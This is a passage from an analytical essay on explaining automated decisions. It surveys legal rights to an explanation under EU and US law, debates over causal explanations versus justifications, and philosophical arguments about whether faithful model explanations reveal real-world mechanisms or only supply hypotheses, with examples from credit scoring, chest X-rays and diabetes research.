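A single counterfactual might not be enough to contest a decision. For example, a lender might approve men with high income or high savings, but women only with high savings. If it refuses a woman with high income and low savings, it can truthfully tell her that high savings would have led to approval. But that doesn't reveal that the lender would have approved a man with the same finances, which she needs to know to challenge the refusal.

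The judgment also requires that the explanation let the person understand which of her data the company used, so the lender would have to disclose that it used her sex. A sensible explanation under this ruling would list both the data used and the changes that would have altered the decision. If the lender instead used a feature that correlates with sex, even this list might not alert her, and somebody would have to compare the model's decisions for men and women.

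### Rights to an explanation in late 2026

Several other laws now require explanations of automated decisions, each in different words:

| Law | When it applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision |
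| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit law | Refusals and other adverse actions by lenders | The principal reasons |

The GDPR right is in force. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice interpreted "solely automated" broadly, so a credit score counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that they were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

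It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Its original starting date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act as a whole became applicable on 2 August as planned, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply to areas such as employment and essential services until 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113*, which sets these dates, postpones the classification rules but not Article 86. The right therefore seems to apply already, but the rules that define which systems it covers do not, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

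Article 86 may not help loan applicants, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that the Consumer Credit Directive provides that right for credit scoring. The directive also has a lower threshold than the GDPR, because automated processing only has to be involved in the assessment. Member states must apply their national versions from 20 November 2026, so courts have had almost no time to interpret the directive.

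American lenders that refuse an application must send the applicant a notice giving the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues conclude from the wording of the rules and the purpose of the legislation that these reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. The notice is meant to be selective, like an everyday explanation. But the applicant doesn't choose the comparison behind it, and a different comparison can produce different reasons, as the dispute over the bank's reference applicant showed.

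### Causes and justifications

None of these laws names an explanation method, and no method satisfies them by itself. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all depend on choices such as which inputs to compare and how to measure distance. The paper's criteria include stability, meaning that similar people should get similar explanations, and resistance to manipulation. A company has to settle all of this before it sends someone an explanation, and the recipient can't see how it did so.

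Górski's objection goes further, because it applies even to faithful explanations. Suppose a bank accurately tells an applicant that her age, 55, contributed 40% to her rejection. She still doesn't know why a bank is allowed to count her age against her. Górski compares this with a court case. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the firing of neurons that led to the verdict. A judge who relied on an expert can't merely report that the expert had decided. Górski thinks a bank that buys a score from an agency should have to meet the same standard.

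He calls this *justification* and wants courts to interpret the existing right to an explanation as including it. As evidence that technical explanations are not enough, he cites studies in which lawyers saw documents that highlighted the passages with the most influence on a model. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlighting, which looked nothing like the arguments they normally work with. He also reports that the Berlin data protection authority was the first to require a justification for decisions that involve automated processing.

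Górski is right that a cause and a justification are different things, and that a person contesting a decision usually needs both. But a justification disconnected from the model is dangerous. For example, a bank whose model refused someone because of her postcode could write a convincing letter about her low savings. Górski suggests that language models might draft such letters from the details of the case and the results of explanation methods, with logical rules to limit mistakes. Fluent letters would then take almost no effort to write, but someone would still have to check that changing the savings changes the decision. The standard in CK's case offers some protection against false justifications because it emphasises what the company actually applied.

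Courts have disagreed about how specific an explanation must be. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the weights that a system uses across all cases. The legal adviser to the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case also wanted reasons for the individual result. The difference matters because a model may rely mostly on income across all cases but refuse one applicant because of her credit history. If she saw only the general weights, she would try to raise her income instead of fixing her credit history.

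### What connects a model to the world

Scientists who explain a model usually hope to learn about the phenomenon it represents. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that opacity is less of an obstacle to this understanding than *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

An opaque network that predicts floods from upstream rainfall can help hydrologists understand when and where floods happen, even if nobody can follow its calculations, because they have independent evidence that rain upstream causes floods. An equally opaque network might use how often people charge their phones to predict whether they will repay loans. Without comparable evidence linking phone charging to repayment, the second network would leave an economist puzzled, however accurate it was, and a readable version of its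 formula would not help much.

Sullivan distinguishes how a model works from how a phenomenon *possibly* works and how it *actually* works. A model can suggest a possible cause at an early stage. Showing that this is the actual cause takes evidence about the phenomenon from experiments, established theory or other data. More detail about the model cannot replace this evidence.

### A reliable model with a faithful explanation

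Oh and Jin use this idea to argue against a common way of using explanations in science. Researchers train a network to predict a disease, confirm that it is accurate, explain it with a method they consider faithful, and then present the important features as a discovery about the disease. They have checked that the model h predicts the outcomes of the phenomenon f, and that the explanation g describes h. Oh and Jin argue that these two checks do not show that g describes how f works. More accuracy and more faithfulness would not help, because neither check tests how the phenomenon is organised.

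They work through cases in which the model agrees with the world to an increasing extent. The laterality markers on chest X-rays are an easy case, since the networks failed at new hospitals. A harder case is the way a patient's body is positioned for the X-ray. Suppose that sick and healthy patients are positioned differently everywhere that researchers can test. One network detects the disease itself and another detects only the positioning:

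| Patient | Network that detects disease | Network that detects positioning |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, in the usual position for sick patients | sick | sick |
| Healthy, in the usual position for healthy patients | healthy | healthy |
| Sick, in the usual position for healthy patients | sick | healthy |

Only the last patient distinguishes the two networks, and by assumption no hospital has such a patient in its records. Collecting more of the same kind of data can't help, because both networks will give the same outputs on it. Researchers would have to create or find a case that distinguishes them, for example by editing images or finding a ward that positions all its patients alike. To do either, they must already suspect that positioning matters and know how to separate it from the disease.

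A faithful explanation helps here because it would show that the second network uses positioning, but it can't show whether positioning is part of the disease. Any radiologist knows that it isn't. When the feature is a gene or a pattern of brain activity, though, nobody may know whether it is a cause or only a marker, and the explanation looks the same in either case.

Oh and Jin then imagine a model that gives the right answer for every possible input. Even this doesn't reveal the mechanism. The smooth loan rule offers a simple analogy, because

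x + y − xy = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

The left side adds income and savings and subtracts their overlap. The right side multiplies the two shortfalls and subtracts the result from 1. The two sides always give the same output through different steps. If a lender's model used the steps on the left and the world followed those on the right, even a perfectly faithful account of the model's steps would misdescribe the world. If the model's steps matched the world's, a scientist who believed the account would be right by luck, because her evidence would have been the same either way.

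This part of the argument is convincing for mechanisms. Finding a circuit in a neural network, for example, shows only how the network gets its answer. The argument is weaker for counterfactual relations, which Oh and Jin also count as part of a phenomenon's structure. If a model gave the right outcome for every input, including deliberately changed ones, a true statement about how its output responds to a change would also be true of the world. But ordinary validation can't establish that a model is this accurate, because it mostly uses inputs that nobody has deliberately changed. A barometer, for example, predicts storms well even though moving its needle does not change the weather.

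Researchers could instead build known causes into a model so that it can't use positioning. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model may describe the phenomenon correctly, but they point out that this knowledge came from the researchers who designed the model. The knowledge is also limited to what the researchers built in, so the model may use the right causes but combine them in a way that has no counterpart in nature.

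### Reliable predictions and new hypotheses

The philosopher Juan Durán defends computational reliabilism, which holds that people can be justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability can include the software's robustness, its basis in scientific theory, its assessment by experts and its acceptance in a scientific community. Oh and Jin agree about predictions, since a doctor can reasonably believe a diagnosis from a model with an excellent record. They object when the claim is about mechanisms, because a record of correct diagnoses is little evidence for such claims. The two positions are compatible if claims about predictions are kept separate from claims about mechanisms. Mattioli and colleagues report that Durán does not regard the output of current explainability methods as genuine explanations.

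A more modest defence is that explanations supply hypotheses. Oh made this case earlier in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, drawing on a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. They trained models on stained sections of human pancreas and used attention and attribution methods to see what the models relied on. Researchers have traditionally focused on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best model relied more on two other cell types and on nerve tissue.

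Klein and colleagues turned what they saw in the heat maps into quantities they could measure in the tissue, such as the distance in micrometres between fat cells and islets (clusters of hormone-producing cells). In statistical models that controlled for age, sex and body mass index, the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells, which suggests that substances released by fat cells may affect the islets.

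The heat maps were evidence only about a model, but the measured distance is evidence about the pancreas. In this way, an explanation can contribute to science without being taken as a description of nature. The result is still an association, so fat cells might damage the islets, or the disease might change the tissue around them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* describes the findings as real contributions to understanding how the disease develops, which is somewhat more than a correlation in tissue samples can establish.

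Oh and Jin are more cautious in their later paper. They accept that explanations can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but add that even a candidate hypothesis needs support from outside the model. Without that support, nobody can tell an interesting feature from an accident of the training data. This requirement seems too strict for the first stage of research, when a scientist may want to follow up a surprising feature because no theory predicts it. It is reasonable as a condition for publishing the feature as a finding.

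### When validation is enough

Some critics doubt that explanations are the right tool even for practical decisions. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that they give doctors "false hope". A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but the doctor has to guess what mattered about them, and people tend to guess in the model's favour. These critics prefer thorough validation, which means testing the model's accuracy on new patients, including patients at other hospitals. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* replies that human experts are prone to confirmation bias too, and that science has found ways to manage it. That is a reason to test explanations carefully, but it doesn't show that they help a doctor at the bedside.

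The critics are largely right when a hospital is deciding whether to use a diagnostic model. The hospital needs to know how often the model is wrong for patients like its own, and a trial measures that directly. Tests at new hospitals would have exposed the faulty X-ray networks without any heat maps. The heat maps became useful afterwards, because they helped show what had gone wrong and what to fix.

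Validation can't detect that a model relies on a marker like patient positioning if the marker works everywhere the model is tested, and the model may then fail suddenly when a hospital changes how it positions patients. Validation also measures average accuracy across many cases. CK would have gained nothing from learning that the assessment was right for 90% of customers, because she wanted to know whether it was wrong about her.

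### Evidence for each purpose

For each purpose, the table lists what an explanation, or a substitute for one, must connect to and what kind of evidence can show that connection.

| Purpose | Required connection | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand a refusal | The comparison the applicant has in mind | Tests of whether applicants can correctly say what would have changed the decision |
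| Contest a decision | The data and principles actually applied, and the rules the decision must obey | Reruns with changed data, and access to the model for a court or authority |
| Get a better decision next time | Changes the person can make | Reruns after realistic changes, and a check that the lender will still honour them after retraining |
| Decide whether to rely on a model | The outcomes it predicts | Validation on the people and places where it will be used |
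| Find and repair a fault | The model's computation | Changes to inputs or internal features, with controls |
| Suggest a hypothesis | A feature that someone can measure outside the model | Measurements of the phenomenon, compared with existing theory |
| Establish a mechanism | The causes at work in the phenomenon | Experiments on the phenomenon itself |
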